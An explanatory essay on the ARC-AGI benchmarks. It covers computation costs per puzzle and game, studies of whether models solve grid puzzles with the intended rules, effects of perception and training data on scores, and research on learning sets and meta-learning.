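Suppose a correct answer is worth $5. A quick method is right 60 percent of the time and uses 20 cents of computation, so it gains $2.80 on average. A slow method is right 90 percent of the time but uses $2 of computation, so it gains $2.50, which makes the quick method better. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the slow method becomes better, because it gains $4.30 and the quick one gains $2.98.

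Under resource rationality, the right amount of search depends on how many resources thinking takes. A machine that needs few resources to consider each possibility may be acting sensibly when it considers far more of them than a person would, so it is risky to infer poor judgement from a large search. But resource rationality doesn't tell us how to compare two thinkers who need different amounts of resources to think, which is the problem with comparing people and machines.

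### Four costs

A system can use computation at four points. Preparation happens before the system encounters the task, as in evolution, childhood or pre-training. Adaptation changes the system to suit the task, as test-time training does. Search tries possible rules or answers, and execution applies the finished skill to new cases.

Solvers use most of their computation at different stages. CompressARC, which has no pre-training, uses nearly all of it on adaptation. For each puzzle, Greenblatt's method uses most of its computation to search for a correct Python program, which can then transform a thousand more grids with almost no further computation. A model that reasons its way to each answer in words may have to repeat much of its reasoning for every new grid. The puzzles hardly test this difference, because most have only one test input.

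Preparation is the hardest input to account for. As Chollet argues, natural selection has put only a little information into human genes, but this took hundreds of millions of years and the lives and deaths of an immense number of animals. Evolution's contribution to a person is therefore small if we count the information and very large if we count the process that produced it, while pre-training is large by either measure.

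Another factor is how many tasks the preparation cost is spread over. In this invented example, all three solvers are equally accurate. The person's upbringing costs $300,000 and prepares them for a million mental tasks over a lifetime. The small solver costs $1,000 to develop and is used on only 1,000 puzzles. The large model costs $1 billion to train and answers 10 billion requests.

| | Cost of solving one puzzle | With all preparation charged to 1,000 puzzles | With preparation spread over every use |
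|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $0.50 | $300.50 | $0.80 |
| Small solver | $0.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Large model | $0.20 | $1,000,000.20 | $0.30 |

The large model is the cheapest in the first column and by far the most expensive in the second. It is the cheapest again in the third, but only because people use it so much. If it handled one billion requests instead of ten billion, its cost in that column would be $1.20 and the person would be the cheapest.

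Dividing the computation used in training across all of a model's uses is reasonable if the training helps with all of them. If a developer trained the model on a million synthetic grid puzzles, that computation should be counted only toward grid puzzles. Outsiders can rarely separate general training from task-specific training, since companies don't publish what their models practised on.

### What the grid puzzles cost

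Published costs per puzzle mostly cover adaptation, search and execution. Vahdati and colleagues collected these figures in early 2026.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% at $0.17 | 33.6% at $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% at $1.88 | 68.8% at $3.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% at $7.17 | 84.6% at $13.62 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% at $11.64 | 54.2% at $15.72 |
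| Land's combination of three companies' models | 94.5% at $11.40 | 72.9% at $38.90 |

Spending more doesn't reliably raise a system's score. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro on both tests at less than a quarter of the price. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that accuracy rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost, but only about ten of the systems they surveyed reported costs. The o3 preview gained 12 points from about 170 times as much computation, whereas their estimate implies a gain of 33.

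The cost of a given score has fallen very quickly. Opus 4.6 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than the o3 preview's larger run at about one 2,400th of the estimated cost. That comparison exaggerates the fall, since most of the larger run's cost went toward the last few points. But the smaller run scored 75.7 percent at about $26 per puzzle, and about a year later Gemini 3 Flash scored higher at 17 cents, which is still a 150-fold fall. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of Google's Deep Think scored 45.1 percent at $77.16, and the later version nearly doubled that score at less than a fifth of the cost.

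Cheaper chips and lower profit margins could explain part of the fall in price per puzzle. Another part may come from shifting computation from search to training, since a model trained on similar puzzles needs less search to solve a new one. The price per puzzle would then drop even if total computation, including training, had gone up.

Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person costs 30 to 60 cents per puzzle, assuming one or two minutes of work at median wages, and conclude that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much. Their own figure for Gemini 3 Flash is inconsistent with that conclusion. Their time estimate is also too low. LeGris and colleagues' participants spent more than six minutes per try on the evaluation puzzles, which comes to about $1.80 at the same wage, almost what Opus 4.6 cost.

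The survey's energy comparison has a similar problem. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 2,400 joules in two minutes, and Vahdati and colleagues say AI needs a million to ten million times as much. Even a million times as much is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost more than $130 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. GPT-5.2 Pro's entire price was $11.64. The claim could be true of the o3 preview's larger run. Gemini 3 Flash's 17 cents would buy about 1,300 times the brain's energy, which is still a big gap but much smaller than a million.

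### Astra's bill

ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive to run. ARC Prize gives these totals for Astra on the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort in the Standard harness, Astra cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost 37 times as much. This comparison overstates Astra's relative cost in one respect, because people finished only 42 percent of their attempts at the public games. Including unfinished attempts and the $5 bonus, ARC Prize paid testers about $35 per finished game. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost $342 per game, about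 ten times as much. The true ratio is probably lower, because the semi-private games are harder and fewer people would have finished them.

ARC Prize also estimated the energy a tester's brain used. Twenty watts for a 90-minute session is 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each of the session's nine games. Astra's $475 is about 700,000 times that. But Astra's price covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while the brain figure covers only the energy the brain used. ARC Prize considers brain energy a closer match for an AI's costs than wages are. Comparing it with Astra's electricity use would be closer still, but no one has published that figure.

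In the Standard column, Astra cost almost twice as much at medium effort as at maximum. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a model that thinks harder needs fewer moves. Suppose a level has a limit of 200 moves. A model that understands the level might finish in 30 moves at 30 cents each, for $9. A model that thinks less might spend only 10 cents per move but never find the solution, and use all 200 moves, for $20.

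The harness makes each wasted move more expensive. If Astra had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn, as OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol did, each extra move added the cost of that work again. The dip in cost at low effort also fits this explanation, because a model that fails an early level never plays the later ones, so its run costs less. ARC Prize hasn't published the number of moves at each setting, so outsiders can't check this.

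Costs also fell steadily as effort increased in the Provider Adapter, where Astra won almost everything at every setting. Across runs where both harnesses solved the same game, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. Someone who saw only the effort setting or only the cost could easily misjudge how much Astra computed.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

*ARC-AGI-3* says that an intelligent player should use little data, time and computation and take little risk. It uses the number of moves as a proxy for all four, which it calls an "opinionated decision". This measure works for both people and models, whereas a person's thinking can't be counted in tokens. Counting moves also penalises a player that blindly tries everything on the screen.

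The number of moves is a fair proxy for data and risk, since any move in the real world might do damage, but it doesn't measure computation well. A player could write a simulator of the game, try a million sequences of moves in it, and then play the best 12-move sequence in the actual game. Its score would depend only on those 12 moves. ARC Prize saw Astra write search algorithms and planners for individual games in the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code.

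A simulator is only useful to a player that already knows the rules, so this kind of hidden search is mostly planning. But a program could also search for the rules. After ten moves, it could compare a billion possible rules with the frames it had recorded, without making another move. This is the learner that tries every program, and it would score highly on ARC-AGI-3 if the search succeeded.

Money limits the test indirectly. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize stops models at five times the human number of moves because full runs cost tens of thousands of dollars. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize shows cost on a separate axis and describes using few resources as part of "true intelligence". The ARC-AGI-2 contest has a stricter budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

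### Search as a substitute and as a skill

Chollet argued against measuring skill because engineers can increase a system's skill with data or built-in knowledge. Computation can raise it too, as it partly did in the brute-force contest entries of 2020. If a definition ignores computation, a program that tries everything can count as highly intelligent, which is hard to accept.

However, trying every possible program quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are a trillion possible six-step programs. A solver that could narrow each step to five sensible operations would have only 15,625 to try. Good mathematicians also try many ideas that fail, and much of their talent lies in choosing which ideas to try first. On this view, search guided by good judgement is a large part of intelligence.

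Vahdati and colleagues find that unguided search rarely solves more than 30 percent of ARC-AGI-1, while guided systems reach 72 to 80 percent. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from guidance, because the systems differ, they were tested on different sets of puzzles, and the guides are often language models with a great deal of other knowledge. In a more specific example, a solver by Pang built up a library of 538 programs from 1,000 training puzzles and reused them on later ones, which cut its language model calls from 36 to 10 per puzzle. It scored 77.1 percent at a cost of $3.97 per puzzle.

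The second argument seems stronger when a system finds answers after trying fewer of the possibilities. Total computation is a bad guide to this, because a hard problem can require a long search even with excellent judgement. A better test is to limit how many candidates a system may try and count the problems it still solves.

Pang's library also shows that judgement can come from learning. The solver searched less because it had learned more, as the prior-skill view would predict. Counting computation against a system therefore rewards relevant knowledge, whereas Chollet's formula penalises it. If a single score had to include both computation and knowledge, the ranking of a system that knows a lot and one that knows little but searches extensively would depend on how much computation we treat as equivalent to a bit of knowledge. Levin's rate is only one possible choice.

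Reporting computation next to the score is more informative. Chollet takes much the same position on harnesses in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting that companies may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". A comparison of learners would also have to include the cost of preparation, which is the one figure that ARC Prize's leaderboard can't supply.

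## Do the puzzles measure what they claim to measure?

An arithmetic exam made of long word problems partly measures reading, so a pupil who can add may still fail it, and another may pass only because they have seen the questions before. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he had not established the validity of his puzzles, and he wanted researchers to check it with large studies of people. Most of the evidence since then has come from studies of models. Some of it casts doubt on high scores and some on low ones.

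### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC Prize marks only the final grid, so a solver can get a puzzle right using a rule the designer didn't intend. One solved puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the solver understands the idea behind it. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) addressed this in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* by writing ten fairly easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test inputs. A solver that understands a concept should do well on most of its variations.

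People got an average of 91 percent of the test inputs right within three tries, with averages between 83 and 97 percent for each concept. The winning program from the 2020 contest averaged 51 percent. Its highest score was 77 percent, on extending things to a boundary, and its lowest was 23 percent, on copying. GPT-4 averaged 19 percent.

Reasoning models have since matched people's accuracy on these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three of these models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that also fit the demonstrations, or one that did not fit, and did the same for rules that people had written in the 2023 study.

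In one puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that appeared least often, sorted them by size, and took the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right answer, even though the values are code numbers for colours and their order has no meaning.

The table shows first-try results. The models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The last column is the first multiplied by the share of right answers that came with the intended rule.

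| | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 44% |
| People | 73% | 9% | 67% |

Beger and colleagues give about 7 percent for people in the second column, but they count as intended the 19 percent of human rules that nobody could classify. The table leaves those rules out. Either way, o3 was slightly more accurate than people but clearly worse at finding the intended rule.

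This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they worked from rows of numbers while people saw pictures. People given the same rows might also find patterns in the numbers. A stated rule may differ from the method a model used, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked.

Models also score lower when they use unintended rules. Going by the study's figures, o3 produced the right grid 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations. If such rules fail equally often on ARC-AGI-2, a model that scores 95 percent can't be using them on more than about one puzzle in nine, or one in four if its second try is as likely to succeed as its first. Newer models might find unintended rules that fail less often, but the kind o3 used can't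 explain most of the recent scores.

### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave models five other tasks for each puzzle: write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. For the puzzle with pink rectangles, the last task would mean removing the green borders and emptying the yellow holes.

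Five models attempted the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning settings. They produced the right output grid for 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles but did all five jobs correctly for only 21 to 58 percent. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct grids, at 63 percent, but did all five jobs correctly for 39 percent of the puzzles. MiniMax M2.5 produced the right grid for 73 percent but did all five jobs correctly for only 21 percent.

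Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an 88 percent chance of passing each of five independent jobs would pass all five only 53 percent of the time. To see how much the variety of jobs mattered, Beger and colleagues went back to 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given all five jobs once, and in 20.2 percent when given the same job five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and a smaller share seems to come from having to use the rule in different ways.

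The paper's strongest claim is that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake on another task, its mistaken answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer almost has to disagree with a correct program. Each task also took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not see the program it had written.

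On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five jobs more than 8 percent of the time. We don't know how well people would do. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it produced the right output grid, and they did not give people the other jobs.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the usual task but gave models ten test inputs for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the inputs right. It solved at least one input on 93 percent of the puzzles and all ten on 23 percent.

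If the model understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, and never slipped, both figures would be 63 percent. If each answer had an independent 63 percent chance of being right, the model would get all ten right on about 1 percent of the puzzles. The real result is in between, so the model often has part of a rule or applies a good rule unreliably. A test with one input per puzzle, like most of ARC-AGI-1, can't distinguish partial from full understanding. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause, because the models between them solved all ten inputs on 69 percent of the puzzles.

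Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence that the models' understanding is not superficial. They recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations, then compared puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with puzzles that required different ones. In the middle layers, the activity was more alike for puzzles with the same operation in 73 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent expected by chance. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72 percent, compared with 60 percent when they measured only the grids' appearance. Qwen therefore seems to represent operations in a way that carries over between quite different puzzles. The researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

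### Failing to see the grid

A solver that can't make out the shapes will fail however well it reasons. In Beger and colleagues' experiments, o3 got 77 percent of the answers right when it received the grids as numbers and 6 percent when it received them as images. Its score on images rose to 29 percent when it could run image-processing code. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong.

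When the puzzles are given as images, accuracy understates the models' grasp of the rules, because poor vision leads to wrong grids even when the rule is right. Using code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the test inputs but drew the right grid for only 29 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24 and 6 percent. Accuracy overstates the models' grasp when the puzzles are given as numbers, because some of the right grids come from unintended rules.

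Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning. They had a model describe each image separately in words, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8 to 20 percent.

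On another test, ACRE, the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up. The weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22 percent alone and 34.5 percent with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5 percent, not far below GPT-4o's own 93 percent. Most of the gap between the two models on this test therefore came from differences in visual perception.

The evidence on grid puzzles is weaker. Wang and colleagues examined 44 of GPT-4o's failures on Mini-ARC and attributed 39 to perception. But they classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so when the model misread a grid, we can't tell whether it would have reasoned correctly if it had read the grid correctly. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles.

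ARC Prize sends models the grids as numbers, so trouble reading images doesn't directly lower their official scores. But this format adds a different difficulty, because squares that touch vertically end up far apart in the text. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find a puzzle much harder in this form. Models are therefore usually compared with people who were given a more convenient format.

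*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the format can matter. The researchers treated each puzzle as turning one image into another and used a standard image-recognition design. Their network trained only on ARC puzzles, with further training on each new puzzle at test time, and scored 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the average person.

In Chollet's scheme, seeing objects is a prior rather than part of what the puzzles are supposed to test, so a low score from a solver that lacks it is weak evidence of how well the solver learns.

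Trouble reading the grids is therefore a good reason to distrust low scores, particularly from models that work from images. It doesn't cast doubt on high scores, since a model that gets 95 percent of the grids exactly right can evidently read them.

### Practice and exposure

Practice on similar puzzles is the most serious reason to doubt high scores, because it makes a model look like a more efficient learner than it is.

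When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The ARC software assigns those colours to those numbers, but the instructions never mentioned ARC or the colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data are well represented in the model. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much the model practised on the puzzles. The puzzles and their colour code have been public since 2019, so a model could have learned the code from ordinary web pages.

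ARC Prize believes that the leading models have also trained on many puzzles like those in its first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally", but companies rarely disclose what data they train their models on.

Researchers can test for the effects of familiarity by changing how the puzzles look to the model. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and left everything else the same. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79 to 65 percent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

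They conclude that the model had overfitted to the numbers, meaning it had learned patterns that work only with the usual code. Alternatively, language models may have more trouble reading rows of punctuation than rows of digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate the two explanations.

If the compact-capacity view is right, replacing one arbitrary code with another should make little difference. GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test, and a third on the harder one, which is more than that view predicts. But it still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a format it had probably practised much less, so most of its skill did not depend on the code.

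Another check is to test models on new puzzles. The reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54 percent on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31 percent on the new ones. Some of that drop may be because the new puzzles are harder. For example, the answer to an old counting puzzle is usually a simple bar, while the new ones require coloured stripes drawn over the original grid.

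### Opus 5 and the Witness games

The clearest dispute about targeted training concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It scored 30.2 percent on that test, compared with 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning.

Guanghan Ning then tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests are scored differently, so the gains are hard to compare, but comparing rankings avoids that problem. Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3, and that lead disappeared on Witness.

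In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It had almost no experience of the game by then, so in Chollet's terms nearly all its knowledge of the rules must have come from priors. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same genre.

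Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. He added that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Ning later agreed that the gains were broad, though far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects developers to train on more and more unusual cases until models can handle a wide range of abstract tasks, as he thinks happened with programming.

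Both explanations can be partly true. Opus 5 probably got better at unfamiliar games in general and better still at games like ARC Prize's. If so, its ARC-AGI-3 score reflects a real improvement but overstates its size.

ARC Prize tries to keep such preparation out of its official results. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparing for particular public games from preparing for the whole type of game, and aims to report only systems that have done neither. It compares them to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. ARC Prize can inspect a harness or refuse to use it, but it can't enforce this standard on training, which takes place inside the companies. It also makes the hidden games unlike the public ones, but a developer can invent many kinds of games to train on without seeing the hidden ones.

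### One kind of puzzle

Pfister and Jud objected in 2025 that ARC tests only one class of puzzle. Every grid puzzle has an exact answer, and the demonstrations let a solver check a proposed rule at once. Many real problems have neither feature. A doctor with an unusual patient may have several reasonable treatments and can't test each on past cases before choosing one.

Even if a model solved every puzzle without shortcuts or practice, the test would cover only part of what people mean by general intelligence. Aguilera Briones describes a rival proposal by 33 authors that defines AGI as matching the range of abilities of a well-educated adult, using a standard psychological theory of those abilities. When these authors tested current AI systems, they found critical weaknesses in basic abilities such as storing long-term memories. None of the ARC tests measures long-term memory, because a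 solver starts each puzzle or game from scratch.

Even on grid puzzles, a model's average score can depend heavily on the mix of puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B got 83 percent of Mondorf and colleagues' test inputs right for puzzles about centres, but 36 percent for "same and different" and 33 percent for counting.

Scores also depend on the size of the answer. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 scored 80 percent on counting puzzles when it was given the grids as numbers, while people scored 61 percent. On "clean up" puzzles, where the solver removes stray squares and has to copy the rest of the grid exactly, o3 scored 47 percent and people scored 89 percent. These puzzles partly measure the ability to reproduce a large grid without mistakes.

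ARC-AGI-3 added exploration and finding goals but kept the same kind of material. Its designers can reasonably answer that no single test could cover everything, and that a narrow test can still reveal a gap in a system's abilities. A low score on puzzles that people find easy does reveal one, but a high score doesn't rule out others.

### What the scores predict

A valid test of learning should predict how well a system learns things outside the test. ARC Prize says its tests have had some success at this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of reasoning models, and says that progress on the first two ARC-AGI tests signalled the advances behind today's coding agents.

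The claim has some basis, since scores leapt with o3 after years of little progress, and reasoning models later proved very useful for programming.

But this is ARC Prize's own account of one event, written afterwards. It also leaves out the weak result of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. If ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of such models, it missed that one. The paper's evidence is a graph of ARC scores, which doesn't show that other tests missed the same change.

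A better check would be to compare many models with similar scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, and see whether those with higher ARC scores learn unfamiliar work faster. If they don't, ARC scores add little to what we already know about the models. The same study with people would be the kind of validation Chollet asked for.

The tests don't even predict each other very well. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar grid scores, but Sonnet was far better at learning the games, though its harness may have helped.

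### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models mastered the last one or looked likely to. This invites the complaint that it moves the goalposts, so that no achievement ever counts, which resembles the older complaint about the "AI effect".

ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The gap changes as AI improves, so *ARC-AGI-3* calls it a moving target by definition. On this account, the goal has stayed the same since 2019 and only the tests have changed. The series would end when designers could no longer find tasks that people learn easily and machines don't.

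This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. ARC Prize also set the standard for ARC-AGI-3 in advance, and agreed that Astra had met it.

However, a measure of the residual gap doesn't show how large that gap is. A teacher who tests pupils each year only on what they got wrong the year before will always report low marks, however much they have learned. ARC-AGI-2's designers did something like this when they removed the puzzles that earlier programs had solved. So low scores at the launch of a new version partly result from how ARC Prize designs its tests. The fall from Gemini 3 Deep Think's high score on ARC-AGI-2 to the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 a month later doesn't show how close AI was to human learning in early 2026.

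Aguilera Briones raises the related concern that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect investment and regulation. ARC Prize writes the definition, builds the tests and decides when a system has passed. It may do all three well, but an outside body that could confirm or dispute its judgments would make them more credible.

### Which scores survive

The recent scores above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 are valid measures of skill. The puzzles were hidden, the answers had to be exact, and shortcuts of the kind o3 used would have failed too often to produce such scores. These models can usually find a rule that works for a new grid puzzle and apply it correctly. But the scores don't show how efficiently the models acquired this skill, because nobody outside the companies knows how much practice the models had.

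CompressARC scored much lower, at 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1, but its score is a cleaner measurement. It had no earlier training, so its experience is known, and anyone can examine its built-in priors. Of all the scores on the grid puzzles, this one comes closest to the comparison Chollet had in mind.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is in between. It used few moves, which shows that it needed little experience of each game once it started playing. How much it had practiced on similar games beforehand is as uncertain as it is for Opus 5, and nobody has published a comparison like Ning's for Astra.

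Low scores from models that worked from images are the weakest evidence about reasoning. Low scores from base models that worked from numbers are better evidence, because reasoning models received the same numbers and did far better. The base models' scores show that they could not solve these puzzles in that format, but not how much of the difficulty was in finding the rule and how much was in keeping track of the grid.

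## How learning efficiency can itself be learned

The prior-skill view requires that practice can make a learner faster at new problems, not just better at familiar ones. Psychologists have known about this effect since at least the 1890s, according to *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019), and experiments with monkeys made it famous.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described giving monkeys 344 problems of the same kind. Each problem used two new objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed under the same object on every trial of a problem, whichever side the object was on. On the first trial a monkey could only guess, so its second choice showed how much it had learned from one trial.

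*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys' second choices were right 52 percent of the time on the first eight problems, barely better than guessing, and more than 90 percent of the time on the last 112. Harlow called this improvement the formation of a "learning set". A monkey can solve any of these problems after one trial if it keeps choosing an object that had food under it and otherwise switches to the other one, a rule known as "win-stay, lose-shift".

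Harlow doubted that his monkeys could still remember the answers to individual problems. He thought they had acquired a general ability instead of hundreds of specific habits. Later experiments suggest that monkeys can have both. In one, the experimenters accidentally repeated 90 problems after a month, and the monkeys did better than chance on the first trial, when only memory could have helped.

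The variety of problems mattered. Monkeys that had 2,000 trials on the same six problems were no better at new problems than monkeys without that training. In another study, monkeys that got ten new problems each day went on to outperform monkeys that got three new ones and seven repeats. But five monkeys that trained mostly on four objects also did very well on new objects. Their experimenter kept changing the pairs and which object had the food, so the monkeys may have needed variety in the answers more than in the objects.

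Psychologists disagreed about what the monkeys had learned. If they had learned the abstract rule, their skill should have carried over fully to reversal problems, in which the food moves to the other object partway through, because the same rule solves those too. In several primate species, practice on the ordinary problems helped only partly with reversals. Medin proposed a simpler explanation. After finding food under many objects, a monkey expects food from any similar object, so it concentrates on the two objects and ignores left and right. It then needs only a little evidence to choose between them. Medin described this as learning "what to expect" more than learning how to learn. If he was right, the monkeys were fast because they had learned a fairly narrow prior.

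Researchers also used learning sets to compare species, but the results were misleading. Thomas reports that a rhesus monkey got 85 percent of second trials right after 400 problems, while a rat got only 60 percent right after 1,800. But the problems were visual, and primates see much better than most other mammals. When Bailey and Thomas gave three rats problems based on smell, they got 87 percent of second trials right on problems 16 to 30. The tasks differed in other ways too, but poor eyesight probably explains part of the first rat's low score, just as trouble reading images explains some of the models' failures on grid puzzles.

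### A slow learner that trains a fast one

Meta-learning is learning across many tasks that makes later tasks quicker to learn. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for neural networks with two loops. In the inner loop, a network with a memory works through one task. Its weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using its memory to store what happens. In the outer loop, the training procedure gives the network many tasks, clears its memory before each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error.

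The outer loop is slow and needs a lot of data, but it produces weights that make good use of the memory, so the finished network can learn a new task in a few steps without further training. Ortega and colleagues give the example of mazes, citing 2016 work by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues. An agent trained on many different mazes learns a strategy for exploring that it can use in a maze it has never seen, while one trained on a single maze learns the way through that maze.

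Ortega and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the flips of biased coins. Each sequence came from a coin with a different, unknown bias, so the network had to estimate the bias from the flips so far. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, for example, the predicted probability of heads is 4/6, or 67 percent. A predictor that uses this formula only has to store the number of heads and tails, not their order. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the trained network's memory states, they found a very similar structure, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

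### Why the fast learner is roughly Bayesian

The coin formula is an example of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning tends towards Bayesian inference more generally. The network isn't told which task it is facing, so it makes the smallest average error by weighting every possible task according to how well it fits the evidence. Tasks that were common in training start with more weight.

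Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which a player must learn which of several options gives the most reward. The trained networks behaved much like ideal Bayesian learners. The two also had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

In the Bayesian account, a learner becomes faster when its training narrows the set of rules it must consider. Suppose a learner knows from its training that a task always follows one of 1,000 equally likely rules. Identifying the rule takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. A learner that must consider every possible 100-bit rule needs 100 bits. If each example answers one yes-or-no question, the first learner needs about ten examples at best, and the second about a hundred.

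In Chollet's terms, training has moved 90 bits from experience to priors. (Whether those bits are knowledge or a strategy for learning is subjective, as he conceded.)

If the real rule isn't one of the 1,000, however, the first learner will never find it, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. A learner can avoid this with little loss of efficiency by giving the familiar rules 99.9 percent of the initial probability and spreading the other 0.1 percent over all the 100-bit rules. It then still needs only about 10 bits to identify a familiar rule, and about 110 for an unfamiliar one. Broad experience therefore needn't make a learner much worse at unfamiliar tasks, as long as the learner reserves some probability for unfamiliar rules. But training doesn't reward this, since every task in training is a familiar one.

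### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its input. This is called in-context learning, and unlike test-time training, it doesn't change the model's weights. It resembles the inner loop of meta-learning, but the explicit objective of pre-training is only to predict text, and nobody has to divide the text into tasks.

Ortega and colleagues explain how meta-learning can arise without anyone planning it. A system with limited memory that reads a long enough stream of data must keep returning to the same memory state. Each stretch of data between two returns then works like a separate short task. Ordinary text also rewards this kind of learning, because a model predicts a document better if it uses the opening to work out the language, subject and format.

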